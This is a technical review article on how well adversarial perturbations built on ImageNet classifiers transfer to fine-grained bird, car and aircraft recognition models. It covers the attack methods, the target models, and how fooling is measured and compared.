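# Transferability of adversarial attacks from ImageNet models to fine-grained recognition datasets

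## Adversarial transfer and the datasets involved

An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier gives it a different label. These alterations often transfer, meaning that an alteration designed to fool one classifier also fools another. Most work on transfer uses two classifiers trained on the same data, typically ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. But alterations can also transfer to classifiers with a different task, such as telling apart bird species, car models or aircraft variants. This task is called fine-grained recognition because the categories are closely related and look similar.

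In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to turn any picture into an adversarial one, using only ImageNet photographs and an ImageNet classifier. They then used the network to alter thousands of aircraft photographs and tested them on a specialised aircraft classifier that had played no part in the training. One such classifier identified the correct aircraft variant in 92% of the unaltered photographs but only 29% of the altered ones.

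The surrogate model is the classifier the attacker has access to and uses to build the attack, here the ImageNet classifier. The target model is the classifier the attacker wants to fool but cannot inspect. The source domain is the images and labels used to train the surrogate, and the target domain is those used to train the target model. An attack built on one ImageNet classifier shows cross-model transfer if it also fools a second ImageNet classifier. It shows cross-domain transfer if it fools a classifier trained on different images and labels, such as an aircraft classifier.

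Write $f_s$ for the surrogate, $f_t$ for the target and $x$ for an image from the target domain. The attacker needs a procedure $M$ that turns $x$ into an altered image such that

$$f_t(M(x)) \neq f_t(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|M(x) - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The second condition is the perturbation budget. It caps the change to each colour value of a pixel but doesn't limit how many pixels change. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the common choice $\epsilon = 10$ lets each value change by up to about 4% of the full range. Everything in $M$ must come from the source domain, that is, from ImageNet pictures and $f_s$. Zhang and colleagues also forbid the attacker to query the target. Other black-box attacks send images to the target and adjust them based on its outputs, but that takes many queries and may alert the owner.

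The condition depends on $f_t$, which the attacker can never evaluate. The attacker therefore optimizes some quantity on the surrogate $f_s$ and hopes that this also affects $f_t$. A label-loss attack pushes the surrogate's final class scores away from the right answer. A feature-disruption attack ignores the labels and tries to disrupt the surrogate's intermediate features, the patterns of activation partway through the network.

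### How the attacks work

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the standard label-loss attack. It works on one image at a time. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget around $x$, computes how the surrogate's classification loss $L$ changes with each pixel value, and moves every value one small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. Any value that has left the allowed range goes back to its edge, and the loop starts again:

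$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\, x_n + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_n, y; f_s)) \,\}.$$

Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss. The formula keeps only the sign of each gradient, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. This suits a constraint that limits each pixel separately. Zhang and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$ and 100 iterations. Three steps in the same direction can therefore move a pixel from its original value to its limit, and most of the remaining iterations adjust the perturbation within limits it has already reached.

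The loss requires a label $y$, which is awkward to choose when the surrogate and target models have different classes. ImageNet has a class for airliners but none for the Boeing 737-400. To run PGD on a photograph of one, the attacker has to supply an ImageNet label, and the obvious choice is the class the surrogate predicts. The attack then moves the image away from a class such as "airliner", but the aircraft classifier does not predict whether an image shows an airliner.

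Even within ImageNet, PGD fits its perturbation too closely to the network it attacks. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, ran nearly the same loop, without the random start, on the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3. The resulting images fooled that network 99.9% of the time but the related Inception-v4 only 14.8% of the time. They compare this to overfitting in ordinary training and address it with a common remedy for overfitting, data augmentation. At each iteration of their diverse-inputs method (DIM), with probability $p$, the attacker randomly resizes the current image, pads it with zeros at random positions, and computes the surrogate's gradient through that transformation. In their experiments, an image 299 pixels wide is enlarged to a random width below 330, then padded to 330. This discourages perturbations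 that raise the loss only at one exact alignment of pixels.

The version of DIM that later papers use as a baseline also carries momentum, a running sum of past gradients:

$$g_{n+1} = \mu\, g_n + \frac{\nabla_x L(T(x_n; p), y; f_s)}{\|\nabla_x L(T(x_n; p), y; f_s)\|_1},$$

where $T$ is the random transformation. The step then follows the sign of $g_{n+1}$ instead of the sign of the latest gradient alone, which steadies the direction of travel. With $p = 0$ and $\mu = 0$ the method falls back to the plain loop. Xie and colleagues set $p$ to 0.5, while Zhang and colleagues use 0.7, both with $\mu = 1$. None of this touches the label problem. DIM makes the perturbation less specific to one network, but the loss it climbs is still about ImageNet classes.

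A perturbation generator moves the cost to an earlier stage. Instead of solving a fresh optimisation problem for each picture, the attacker trains a network $G$ once and afterwards needs a single pass through it per image. One training step goes like this:

1. Feed an ImageNet photograph $x_s$ to $G$, which outputs an image of the same size.
2. Clip that output so that no value differs from $x_s$ by more than $\epsilon$.
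3. Pass both the clean and the clipped image through the surrogate, whose weights stay fixed.
4. Compute a loss from the surrogate's two responses and adjust the weights of $G$ to improve it.

Zhang and colleagues go through the ImageNet training set once, 16 images at a time, which comes to about 80,000 such steps. Their generator shrinks the image, processes the small version in a stack of residual blocks and enlarges it again. By their visualisations, the shrinking part mostly extracts the distinctive features of the object, and the noise enters in the residual blocks. After training, the attacker can feed it a bird or an aircraft as easily as an ImageNet picture, and clips the output in the same way:

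$$x' = \min(x + \epsilon,\ \max(G(x),\ x - \epsilon)).$$

At this stage the procedure needs neither a label nor the surrogate.

What the generator learns depends on the loss in step 4, and both kinds of attack exist in this form. The cross-domain attack (CDA) of Naseer and colleagues, from 2019, uses a loss on the surrogate's class scores. It was also, to Zhang and colleagues' knowledge, the first attempt at the strict cross-domain problem, though in the other direction: the source was a set of chest X-rays with a classifier for them, and the targets were ImageNet models. Zhang and colleagues' own Beyond ImageNet Attack (BIA) is a feature-disruption attack. It takes the surrogate's activations at one chosen intermediate layer $L$ and trains the generator to make those of the altered image point away from those of the clean one, by minimising their cosine similarity:

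$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\ \cos\big(f_s^L(x_s'),\ f_s^L(x_s)\big).$$

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of transferable attacks, also lists LTP (Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations), another generator-based attack like BIA. LTP trains its generator to maximise the distance between the clean and adversarial feature maps.

### ImageNet and the three fine-grained datasets

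Almost all the evidence on transfer from ImageNet to fine-grained recognition comes from the same three target datasets. They are small by comparison.

| Dataset | What a class is | Classes | Training images | Per class | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | object category | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | about 1,280 | 50,000 |
| CUB-200-2011 | bird species | 200 | 5,994 | about 30 | 5,794 |
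| Stanford Cars | make, model and year | 196 | 8,144 | about 42 | 8,041 |
| FGVC Aircraft | aircraft variant | 100 | 3,334 | about 33 | 3,333 |

For ImageNet the last column gives the validation images, which transfer studies use for testing. FGVC Aircraft has a further 3,333 validation images.

In this literature, "ImageNet" means the subset used in the annual recognition contest described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The organisers collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid crowd workers to check them. They picked the 1,000 categories so that none contains another, which means a list with "dog" on it could not also include "whippet". They listed dogs by breed, and in 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120. *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection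 Dataset* (Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2017) also counts about 60 bird species among the categories.

Roughly 18% of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds or bird species, so an ImageNet classifier has already had to learn some of what a bird classifier needs. The difference between broad and fine-grained datasets is one of degree, and it varies with the subject. *Bilinear CNNs for Fine-grained Visual Recognition* (2015) notes that airplanes are less well represented in ImageNet than birds. If familiarity with the subject determined how well attacks transfer, we would expect different results on bird and aircraft datasets.

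CUB-200-2011 holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, roughly doubled the number of images per species of an earlier version and had crowd workers filter the pictures. Birds take many poses and often fill only a small part of a cluttered frame, which makes the task hard. Caltech, the university that hosts the dataset, attaches a warning to it: some of the images also occur in ImageNet, so the CUB test set may overlap with the training set of an ImageNet model. For transfer research this means that source and target domain are not strictly separate in the case of birds. A generator trained on ImageNet may have practised on a few of the very photographs it later attacks. (The test set has 5,794 images by the official count. Zhang and colleagues give that figure in their appendix but 5,740 in their main table.)

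Stanford Cars has 16,185 photographs in 196 classes, most of them as specific as "2012 BMW M3 coupe". The third dataset, FGVC Aircraft, has the most carefully defined classes. In *Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft*, Maji, Rahtu and colleagues (2013) started from exact model designations such as Boeing 737-76J and merged those that look the same from outside into variants. The variant 737-700, for example, covers 87 designations. The dataset has 100 images of each of its 100 variants, which belong to 70 families from 30 manufacturers. The photographs come from about ten hobbyist aircraft spotters and are usually sharp, with the aircraft well centred, so they are much tidier than the typical bird photograph.

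Several Boeing variants differ mainly in length, which is hard to judge from a single photograph, and Maji and colleagues suggest that counting the windows may be the best way to tell them apart. Their baseline, which predates the use of deep networks on this dataset, recognised 94% of Eurofighter Typhoons but only 6% of Boeing 737-300s. To separate such similar variants, a classifier has to learn distinctions that no ImageNet class requires.

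### The target classifiers and the standard test

The usual targets are classifiers trained by Destruction and Construction Learning (DCL). Chen, Bai and colleagues observe in *Destruction and Construction Learning for Fine-grained Image Recognition* that closely related categories share their overall shape and differ in local detail. Removing the overall shape from the training images therefore forces the network to use the detail.

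The "destruction" step cuts the image into a grid, by default 7 by 7, so a 448 by 448 pixel input gives squares 64 pixels wide. Within each row, the method adds a random number between $-k$ and $k$ to the position of every square and sorts the squares by the result, then does the same within each column. Each square moves fewer than $2k$ places along its row or column, which means at most three with $k = 2$, the best setting on birds. The shuffling breaks up the bird's outline but keeps its eye, beak and wing markings near their original positions. The network receives the intact and shuffled copies with the same label and has to classify both.

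Shuffling also creates patterns not found in real photographs, such as hard edges where unrelated squares meet. Chen and colleagues therefore add a second output that learns to tell shuffled images from intact ones. By their analysis, this separates the filters that respond to the artificial patterns from those that respond to real detail. They call the loss for this output an adversarial loss, but it is unrelated to adversarial examples, and DCL includes no training against attacks.

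For the "construction" part, a third output predicts the original row and column of every square, with a penalty for the distance between the prediction and the truth. This makes the network learn how the parts of an object fit together. The full objective is a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \mathcal{L}_{cls} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \gamma \mathcal{L}_{loc},$$

with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ throughout. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the step size in PGD.) The location weight $\gamma$ is 1 for birds and 0.01 for cars and aircraft, whose bodies are rigid. For their main aircraft result Chen and colleagues also coarsen the grid to 2 by 2, because the number of engines or wheels is itself a clue and finer shuffling would destroy it.

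DCL discards both extra outputs after training, leaving the backbone, which is the ordinary feature-extracting network, and its classifier. A DCL target is a standard architecture with unusual weights, and its backbone starts from ImageNet pretraining. DCL improves accuracy modestly over plain fine-tuning of a ResNet-50, from 85.5% to 87.8% on birds and from 92.7% to 94.5% on cars.

Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on these classifiers. For each of the three datasets, they used DCL models with three backbones: ResNet-50, SENet154 and SE-ResNet101. They added the last two, which learn to reweight their own feature channels; Chen and colleagues had used ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The nine target models have accuracies before any attack of about 87% on birds, 93 to 94% on cars and 92% on aircraft. Their inputs are 448 by 448 pixels, although the generators train on ImageNet images of 224 by 224.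 The perturbation budget is $\epsilon = 10$, and the score is the target's accuracy over the whole test set after the attack. The surrogates are four publicly available ImageNet classifiers: VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169.

Later papers kept this setup. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) tests its attack on DCL models with the same three backbones. So does *NAT* (2025), which targets individual neurons. The accuracies it reports before the attack are within about 0.1 percentage points of those reported by Zhang and colleagues, which suggests that both papers used the same trained models. *IDATA* (2026), which generates adversarial images with a diffusion model, still includes CUB-200-2011 and Stanford Cars among its test datasets.

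The shared test makes attacks easy to compare, but it has two limits. First, all nine targets were trained with DCL, a method designed to favour local detail, so the results are direct evidence only about DCL classifiers and indirect evidence about fine-grained classifiers in general. Second, none of the four surrogates has the same architecture as any of the targets. When an attack is weaker against a bird classifier than against an ImageNet classifier, the score after the attack therefore can't be used to determine how much of the drop comes from the different network and how much from the different images and labels.

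## How cross-domain fooling is measured

The attacker wants to change the target model's prediction, so the most direct score is how often the prediction changes. Most papers on fine-grained targets lead with a different score. Zhang and colleagues state the problem in terms of changed predictions but report the target's accuracy under attack. Others report success rates, but they do not all define success the same way. Simple arithmetic relates these scores, but they differ more when the target makes many mistakes without an attack. The ImageNet classifiers in these tests make three or four times as many such mistakes as the car and aircraft classifiers.

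### Four scores and how to convert them

Let $A$ be the share of test images that the target classifies correctly before the attack. Three more shares of the same test set describe what the attack changes:

- $a$: images that were right and become wrong
- $b$: images that were wrong and become right
- $c$: images that were wrong and get a different wrong label

The four scores follow from these:

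$$\text{post-attack accuracy: } A' = A - a + b \qquad\qquad \text{fooling rate} = a + b + c$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{a}{A} \qquad\qquad \text{relative accuracy drop} = \frac{A - A'}{A} = \frac{a - b}{A}$$

Suppose a bird classifier labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and the attack makes it mislabel 620 of those. Of the 100 photographs it had already mislabeled, 20 now get the correct label and 50 get a different wrong one. The classifier now labels 280 + 20 = 300 photographs correctly, so post-attack accuracy is 30%. The prediction changed on 620 + 20 + 50 = 690 photographs, a fooling rate of 69.0%. The attack success rate is 620 out of the 900 photographs originally labeled correctly, or 68.9%. Accuracy fell 60 points from 90%, a relative drop of 66.7%.

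Many tables give only $A$ and $A'$, which determine the relative drop exactly but only bound the other scores. The attack success rate is at least as high as the relative drop, because $b$ cannot be negative. The fooling rate equals $A - A' + 2b + c$, and $b$ and $c$ together cannot exceed the initial error rate $1 - A$, so it lies between $A - A'$ and $2 - A - A'$. This range is 18 points wide for a target that starts at 91% accuracy and 50 points wide for one that starts at 75%.

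The conversion allows a comparison of the results in *NAT*, which reports fooling rates for ImageNet targets but accuracies for fine-grained ones. With one adversarial version per image, the attack lowers the average accuracy of nine fine-grained targets from 90.81% to 40.94%, so their average fooling rate must be between 50% and 68%. The average fooling rate for 16 convolutional ImageNet models is 84%, so the attack fools those models more often.

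Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Structure-Aware Generative Attacks for Enhanced Adversarial Transferability*, criticise earlier work for reporting a single score. They report accuracy, fooling rate and attack success rate, and introduce a fourth score, the accidental correction rate. The conference version, *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency* (Jeong, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses the same definitions. Jeong, Yang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and *NAT* all omit the relative accuracy drop, but readers can compute it from the accuracies they report.

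| Work | Score on ImageNet targets | Score on fine-grained targets | ImageNet test images | Budget $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | accuracy | accuracy | 50,000 | 10 |
| *NAT* | fooling rate | accuracy | 5,000 | 10 |
| Jeong and colleagues | accuracy, fooling rate, success rate, accidental correction rate | the same four | 50,000 | 10 |
| *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* | error rate under attack | none | 1,000 | 16 |

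Papers use the names of these scores inconsistently. *NAT* counts CDA among the papers that report fooling rates, while Jeong and colleagues list CDA under attack success rate. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the February 2026 review and benchmark, "attack success rate" means the share of attacked images that the target gets wrong. The formula doesn't explicitly require that the target classified them correctly before the attack, so the rate equals $1 - A'$. For the bird classifier above, it would be 70%, and it would be 10% even without an attack.

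This probably affects the benchmark's results for an adversarially trained target, a model trained on attacked images to make it more robust. The basic iterative attack scores 39.7% against it, and most of the stronger gradient-based attacks score between 40% and 44%. Much of each score probably comes from errors the model would make without an attack.

### Comparing a 75% model with a 94% model

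Percentage-point drops in accuracy mislead when the two targets start from different levels. Zhang and colleagues attacked two ResNet-50 targets with BIA, their feature-disruption attack, using VGG-16 as the surrogate. Accuracy fell from 74.61% to 25.36% for the ImageNet target and from 94.35% to 39.61% for the Stanford Cars target. The car classifier lost more points (54.7 against 49.3), but its relative drop, the share of its original accuracy that it lost, was smaller (58.0% against 66.0%).

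The choice of score can reverse a comparison even when everything else stays the same. Averaged over about twenty ImageNet models, BIA has an attack success rate of 42.6% and a fooling rate of 49.4% in the tests by Jeong and colleagues. On the nine fine-grained targets the figures are 45.0% and 47.8%. By success rate the fine-grained targets are slightly more vulnerable, and by fooling rate the ImageNet models are. The ImageNet models have more initial errors, and many of those switch to another wrong label under attack. This raises the fooling rate but does the attacker little good. (The ImageNet group also includes transformers and other architectures far from the surrogate, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the dataset.)

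Relative drop and attack success rate are the better choices for comparing across datasets, but both count all the images that the target model classifies correctly equally, no matter how easily an attack could change the prediction. A classifier with 94% accuracy probably gets some borderline images right, and a slight perturbation may be enough to make it misclassify them.

One remedy, used in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021), is to test only the validation images that all seven of the study's models classify correctly before the attack. With no initial errors ($A = 1$), post-attack error, fooling rate, success rate and relative drop are all equal. However, only 19,025 of the 50,000 images met this criterion, and these are presumably the easy ones.

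### Accidental corrections

The share $b$ is an embarrassment for the attacker, because the perturbation has repaired a mistake. Jeong and colleagues give the example of a pelagic cormorant that a classifier takes for an albatross until the attack makes it answer "pelagic cormorant". Post-attack accuracy subtracts such cases from the damage without showing them, the fooling rate counts them as successes, and the attack success rate ignores them. The accidental correction rate reports them separately, as a share of the images that were wrong to begin with:

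$$\text{accidental correction rate} = \frac{b}{1 - A}.$$

For BIA with a VGG-16 surrogate, averaged over the three backbones on each dataset, the scores look like this (in %):

| Target dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative drop | Success rate | Fooling rate | Accidental corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 86.91 | 47.92 | 44.9 | 46.13 | 50.26 | 8.54 |
| Stanford Cars | 93.56 | 59.89 | 36.0 | 37.22 | 38.97 | 13.96 |
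| FGVC Aircraft | 92.07 | 45.38 | 50.7 | 51.52 | 54.06 | 9.24 |

The last two columns correct an error in both versions of the paper, which swap the fooling rate and the accidental correction rate in the rows for the existing attacks. As printed, BIA has a fooling rate of 8.54% on birds, which is impossible. It causes 46% of the correctly classified birds to be misclassified, so it must change the prediction on at least 40% of all birds. The averages that Jeong and colleagues report in another table confirm the swap.

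A second check uses the identity $A' = A(1 - \text{success rate}) + (1 - A)(\text{correction rate})$, where $A$ is the accuracy on clean images and $A'$ the accuracy under attack. The BIA figures satisfy it closely, but those for CDA, the label-loss generator, do not. On birds, CDA's success and correction rates imply an accuracy under attack of about 70%, but the table lists 67.73%. The listed value equals the average of the three figures that Zhang and colleagues had published, so the numbers in the row may come from different runs.

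Accidental corrections have little effect on measured accuracy for fine-grained targets. They add about 1.1 points to BIA's post-attack accuracy on birds and less on cars and aircraft, because these classifiers make few errors for an attack to correct. On ImageNet, where the average target misclassifies 26% of images before the attack, they add about 2.2 points. Failing to account for them therefore understates the attack's success slightly more on ImageNet than on the fine-grained sets.

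The share of initial errors that an attack corrects is also calculated from few images. An aircraft classifier with 92% accuracy makes about 264 errors on the test set, and BIA corrects roughly 24 of them. When Jeong and colleagues add their own method to other attacks, two of the resulting changes in this rate on aircraft are 0.14 points, or about one photograph across all three classifiers. The rate also partly duplicates accuracy. Among five feature-based attacks on birds, the three that leave accuracy at about 48% correct 8.5% to 9.5% of the initial errors, while the two that leave it at 41% or 42% correct only 7.2% to 7.5%. A stronger perturbation seems to push images away from every plausible label, including the right one.

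### How wrong the new label is

All of these scores give every wrong label the same weight, so mistaking one gull for another counts as much as mistaking a gull for a truck. Ozbulak and colleagues studied which wrong labels models predict when an attack transfers between ImageNet models. They used PGD and the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a small perturbation instead of working within a fixed limit. Their seven models ranged from AlexNet to two vision transformers. Each attack aimed to make the surrogate predict a chosen class, but it counted as a success even if the target predicted a different wrong class. This produced 289,244 transferred adversarial examples.

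The target model gave 71.1% of these images a label that was among its five most likely classes for the unaltered image, and 59.6% a label that was among its top three. Since the correct class ranked first, the attack usually changed the prediction to a class ranked second to fifth.

The new labels also tended to stay within the same group of animals. Among examples made from bird photographs, 71.4% were labeled as another of ImageNet's 59 bird classes, and 84.6% of canines were labeled as another canine. Group size explains only a little of this. If the new labels were random among the other 999 classes, about 6% of birds would still be labeled as birds and 13% of canines as canines. Among examples from the 13 cat classes, 51.3% were labeled as another cat, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

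Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that many apparently successful attacks produce plausible confusions, and they doubt that mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count as much as misreading a road sign. They used PGD with a perturbation budget of 38 on the 0 to 255 scale, almost four times the usual 10, and did not test generator-based attacks, so the percentages may not carry over to attacks like BIA. With a smaller budget, the new labels would presumably be at least as close to the original ones.

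If a scoring rule ignored errors within the same group of classes, such as mistaking one bird for another, only 28.6% of the successful attacks on ImageNet's birds would still count. None would count on CUB-200-2011, because every label there is a bird. Errors within a group may also require a smaller perturbation, since the classes lie close together. Equal success rates on ImageNet and on a bird dataset therefore need not mean that the attack disrupted the two models equally.

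Zhang and colleagues, *NAT*, and Jeong and colleagues all score predictions only as right or wrong. The successful attacks that Jeong and colleagues picture include a confusion between two Ferraris, the 458 Italia Convertible and the FF Coupe, and one between a Boeing 737-200 and an Airbus A319. Both count as complete failures for a classifier whose only job is to name the variant, even though a passenger would hardly notice the difference between the two aircraft. A graded score would help. For example, it could use the families and manufacturers in FGVC Aircraft to record whether an attacked Boeing 737-300 is classified as a 737-400 or a Eurofighter.

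### The budget and the 2026 benchmark

A score means little without the perturbation budget. Jeong and colleagues took a BIA generator trained at $\epsilon = 10$ and clipped its output to other budgets at test time. The average accuracy of the fine-grained targets, 90.9% before the attack, changed as follows:

| Budget $\epsilon$ | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained targets (%) | 90.2 | 87.4 | 78.7 | 65.0 | 51.1 | 24.9 |
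| ImageNet targets (%) | 74.8 | 71.4 | 64.6 | 56.1 | 45.4 | 31.8 |

At a perturbation budget of 4 the attack barely works, and at 16 it removes almost three quarters of the accuracy. The fine-grained targets keep more accuracy than the ImageNet targets at the standard budget of 10 but less at 16, so any claim that one domain resists better holds only for the budget tested. The exact budget at which the order switches has no deeper meaning, because the two groups contain different architectures.

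The 2026 benchmark uses the larger budget of 16. It gathers more than a hundred attacks and compares those in each category under common settings, which this field needs. But its listed evaluation settings include only 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images and no fine-grained dataset, and its targets are four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences for the same task. The resulting rankings therefore measure cross-model transfer and may not hold for a bird or aircraft classifier.

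The small image set also limits precision. With 1,000 images and a score near 50%, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. This falls to 0.9 points for the 3,333 aircraft test images and 0.2 for the full ImageNet validation set. Two attacks tested on the same images share much of this error, so the difference between them is usually more reliable than either score.

### Several tries and the choice of attack

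*NAT*, which trains separate generators against individual neurons, also scores attacks that use several generators per image. Each generator makes its own version of the image, and the attack counts as successful if at least one version fools the target. Average accuracy on the fine-grained targets falls from 40.94% with one generator to 17.97% with ten and 12.38% with forty.

More tries can only improve such a score, even if the added attacks are weak. The older attacks in the same comparison get one try each, so 40.94% is the fair figure to compare with BIA's 50.93%. Multiple tries also conflict with the ban on queries, because the attacker must be able to submit ten or forty images and usually needs to see which one worked.

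The figures depend partly on the images. If ten attacks each left 41% of the images correctly classified and failed independently, almost no image would survive all ten. In fact 18% do, even though the generators attack different neurons.

An evaluation also needs a way to choose which attack to test. *NAT* first trains 512 generators briefly, on about 3% of the ImageNet training set. It ranks them by how well they fool a held-out model, meaning an ImageNet classifier that is neither the surrogate nor a target, and fully trains the best 40. This selection stays within the cross-domain setting because the held-out model comes from the source domain, but the choice of model affects the result. In an ablation with 40 tries, average accuracy under attack on the fine-grained targets was 13.6% with DenseNet-121 as the held-out model and 9.5% with ResNet-152. Ranking the generators on the VGG-16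 surrogate gave 14.6%. Nearly all of ResNet-152's advantage comes from one of the three datasets. *NAT* warns of a possible bias, because all the fine-grained targets have backbones derived from ResNet.

Tuning an attack on the target datasets is a more serious problem. One variant of BIA randomly varies the mean and contrast of the training images to imitate other datasets. Zhang and colleagues chose its parameters after comparing results on both the source and target domains. Raising one parameter from 0.25 to 0.75 lowered accuracy on the fine-grained targets by a further 3.16 points. An attacker bound by the paper's own rules could not have made that comparison, so the published results for this variant probably overstate its strength a little.

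### Random noise and repeated training

Even random perturbations may reduce a fine-grained classifier's accuracy, because it relies on small details. A measure of transfer should therefore subtract the effect of random noise of the same size. Zhang and colleagues report that CDA beat Gaussian noise in its original X-ray setting. But Zhang and colleagues, *NAT*, and Jeong and colleagues do not include random noise in their main fine-grained comparisons.

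The lack of a noise baseline matters little for strong attacks, but it does matter for weak ones. For example, PGD with a VGG-16 surrogate lowers the average accuracy of the nine targets from 90.85% to 84.30%. Without a noise baseline, it is unclear how much of this 6.5-point loss comes from the surrogate's gradients and how much from noise alone.

The noise baseline would have to use the perturbation budget as fully as the attack does. Jeong and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.08 decibels for BIA's images. This ratio falls as the average squared change to the image grows. Changing every colour value by exactly 10, the maximum allowed, would give 28.13 decibels, so BIA changes practically every pixel by practically the full amount. Noise drawn uniformly from the range between −10 and 10 would produce only a third of that average squared change. Choosing −10 or +10 at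 random for each value would be a fairer match.

Training the generator also involves chance. Zhang and colleagues retrained it with five more random seeds, using VGG-16 as the surrogate, and tested the resulting generators on the SENet154 targets and, for ImageNet, on ResNet-152. They did this for plain BIA, the random-normalisation variant described above, and an attention variant, which concentrates the feature loss on regions where the surrogate responds strongly. The table gives the mean post-attack accuracy and its standard deviation, in percentage points, over the five new runs and the one originally published.

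| Attack | Birds | Cars | Aircraft | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIA | 52.55 ± 0.69 | 69.55 ± 1.39 | 59.68 ± 1.86 | 42.47 ± 1.10 |
| with random normalisation | 47.30 ± 2.01 | 63.58 ± 0.46 | 53.66 ± 1.81 | 31.36 ± 1.56 |
| with attention | 41.10 ± 0.83 | 58.41 ± 0.57 | 48.67 ± 0.42 | 36.31 ± 0.93 |
| with both | 41.13 ± 2.19 | 56.93 ± 1.33 | 36.92 ± 0.87 | 24.35 ± 1.46 |

The standard deviations range from 0.4 to 2.2 points on fine-grained targets and from 0.9 to 1.6 on ImageNet, so fine-grained results are not clearly noisier. Still, plain BIA left the aircraft classifier with 57.4% accuracy in one run and 62.0% in another. With that much variation, two equally good attacks, each trained once, could easily differ by three points on a single target, and occasionally by five.

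Averaging over nine targets makes the score less noisy, but not as much as averaging nine independent scores would, because the same generator attacks all nine and a lucky run may help on several at once. Many published differences are small relative to the remaining noise. In the tables of Jeong and colleagues, LTP leaves an average accuracy of 49.91% on the fine-grained targets and BIA 51.07%, which is too close to rank them. Their own method improves the strongest attack they build on by 0.85 points on average, and they report no spread in the table. The gap between feature-disruption and plain label-loss attacks is too large for luck to plausibly explain. PGD leaves the SENet154 aircraft classifier with 83.9% accuracy, 24 points above BIA's mean.

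These repeated runs vary only the generator. They all attack the same trained copy of each backbone on each dataset, so it is unknown how much the scores would change against a second bird classifier trained the same way.

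## How large the gap is and for which attacks

Some attacks built on ImageNet models are weaker by a factor of five against fine-grained classifiers, while others lose almost no strength.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same attacks, at the same budget, against seven ImageNet classifiers and the nine fine-grained ones. ResNet-50 gives the cleanest comparison because it is the only architecture in both groups. One ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet, and three others were trained with DCL on birds, cars and aircraft respectively.

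### The same attacks on four ResNet-50 classifiers

With VGG-16 as the surrogate, PGD lowers the ImageNet ResNet-50 from 74.61% to 45.52% accuracy and the bird ResNet-50 from 87.35% to 80.65%. The relative accuracy drops are

$$\frac{74.61 - 45.52}{74.61} = 39.0\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{87.35 - 80.65}{87.35} = 7.7\%.$$

The table gives the same calculation for eight attacks, with percentages computed here from published accuracies. The last column divides the average of the three fine-grained drops by the ImageNet drop, so 100% would mean that the two are equal.

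| Attack | What it attacks | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | labels, image by image | 39% | 8% | 7% | 8% | 20% |
| DIM | labels, image by image | 74% | 20% | 21% | 20% | 27% |
| CDA | labels, with a generator | 51% | 20% | 20% | 22% | 40% |
| DR | features, image by image | 13% | 7% | 4% | 8% | 48% |
| SSP | features, image by image | 65% | 29% | 39% | 40% | 55% |
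| BIA | features, with a generator | 66% | 63% | 58% | 69% | 96% |
| LTP | features, with a generator | 71% | 65% | 63% | 83% | 99% |
| BIA with attention | features, with a generator | 75% | 71% | 76% | 83% | 103% |

Dispersion reduction (DR) and self-supervised perturbation (SSP) are feature-disruption attacks that, like PGD, optimise each image separately. The LTP row comes from *FACL-Attack* (Yang, Jeong and Yoon, 2024), which tested LTP on the same targets.

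DIM shows the gap most clearly. On the ImageNet ResNet-50 it is stronger than BIA, leaving 19% accuracy against BIA's 25%. On the bird classifier the ranking reverses, with DIM leaving 70% accuracy and BIA 33%, so choosing the attack with the better ImageNet score would mean choosing the weaker one for birds. DIM's random resizing and momentum nearly double PGD's effect on ImageNet, but raise its effect on the fine-grained targets from 8% to only about 20%.

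Attacking features instead of labels only partly explains why some attacks keep more of their effect. SSP attacks features and still loses almost half its effect. CDA attacks labels but keeps more of its effect than PGD or DIM, perhaps because it trains a generator on all of ImageNet instead of fitting one picture at a time. The attacks that lose almost nothing combine a loss on features with a trained generator. However, there are few attacks of each kind and they differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of either property.

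A feature loss does not guarantee a strong attack either. DR barely works on ImageNet or on the fine-grained datasets. It keeps 48% of its effect when transferred, but this figure is a ratio of two small numbers and therefore not very informative.

The label-loss attacks give similar results on the three fine-grained datasets, with drops within about three points of each other. SSP, LTP, plain BIA and BIA with attention all do best on aircraft, even though ImageNet covers birds better, which suggests that familiarity with the subject doesn't matter much.

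### Changing the surrogate

DenseNet-169 is a much better surrogate for most of these attacks. Against the same four ResNet-50 classifiers, it produces these relative drops:

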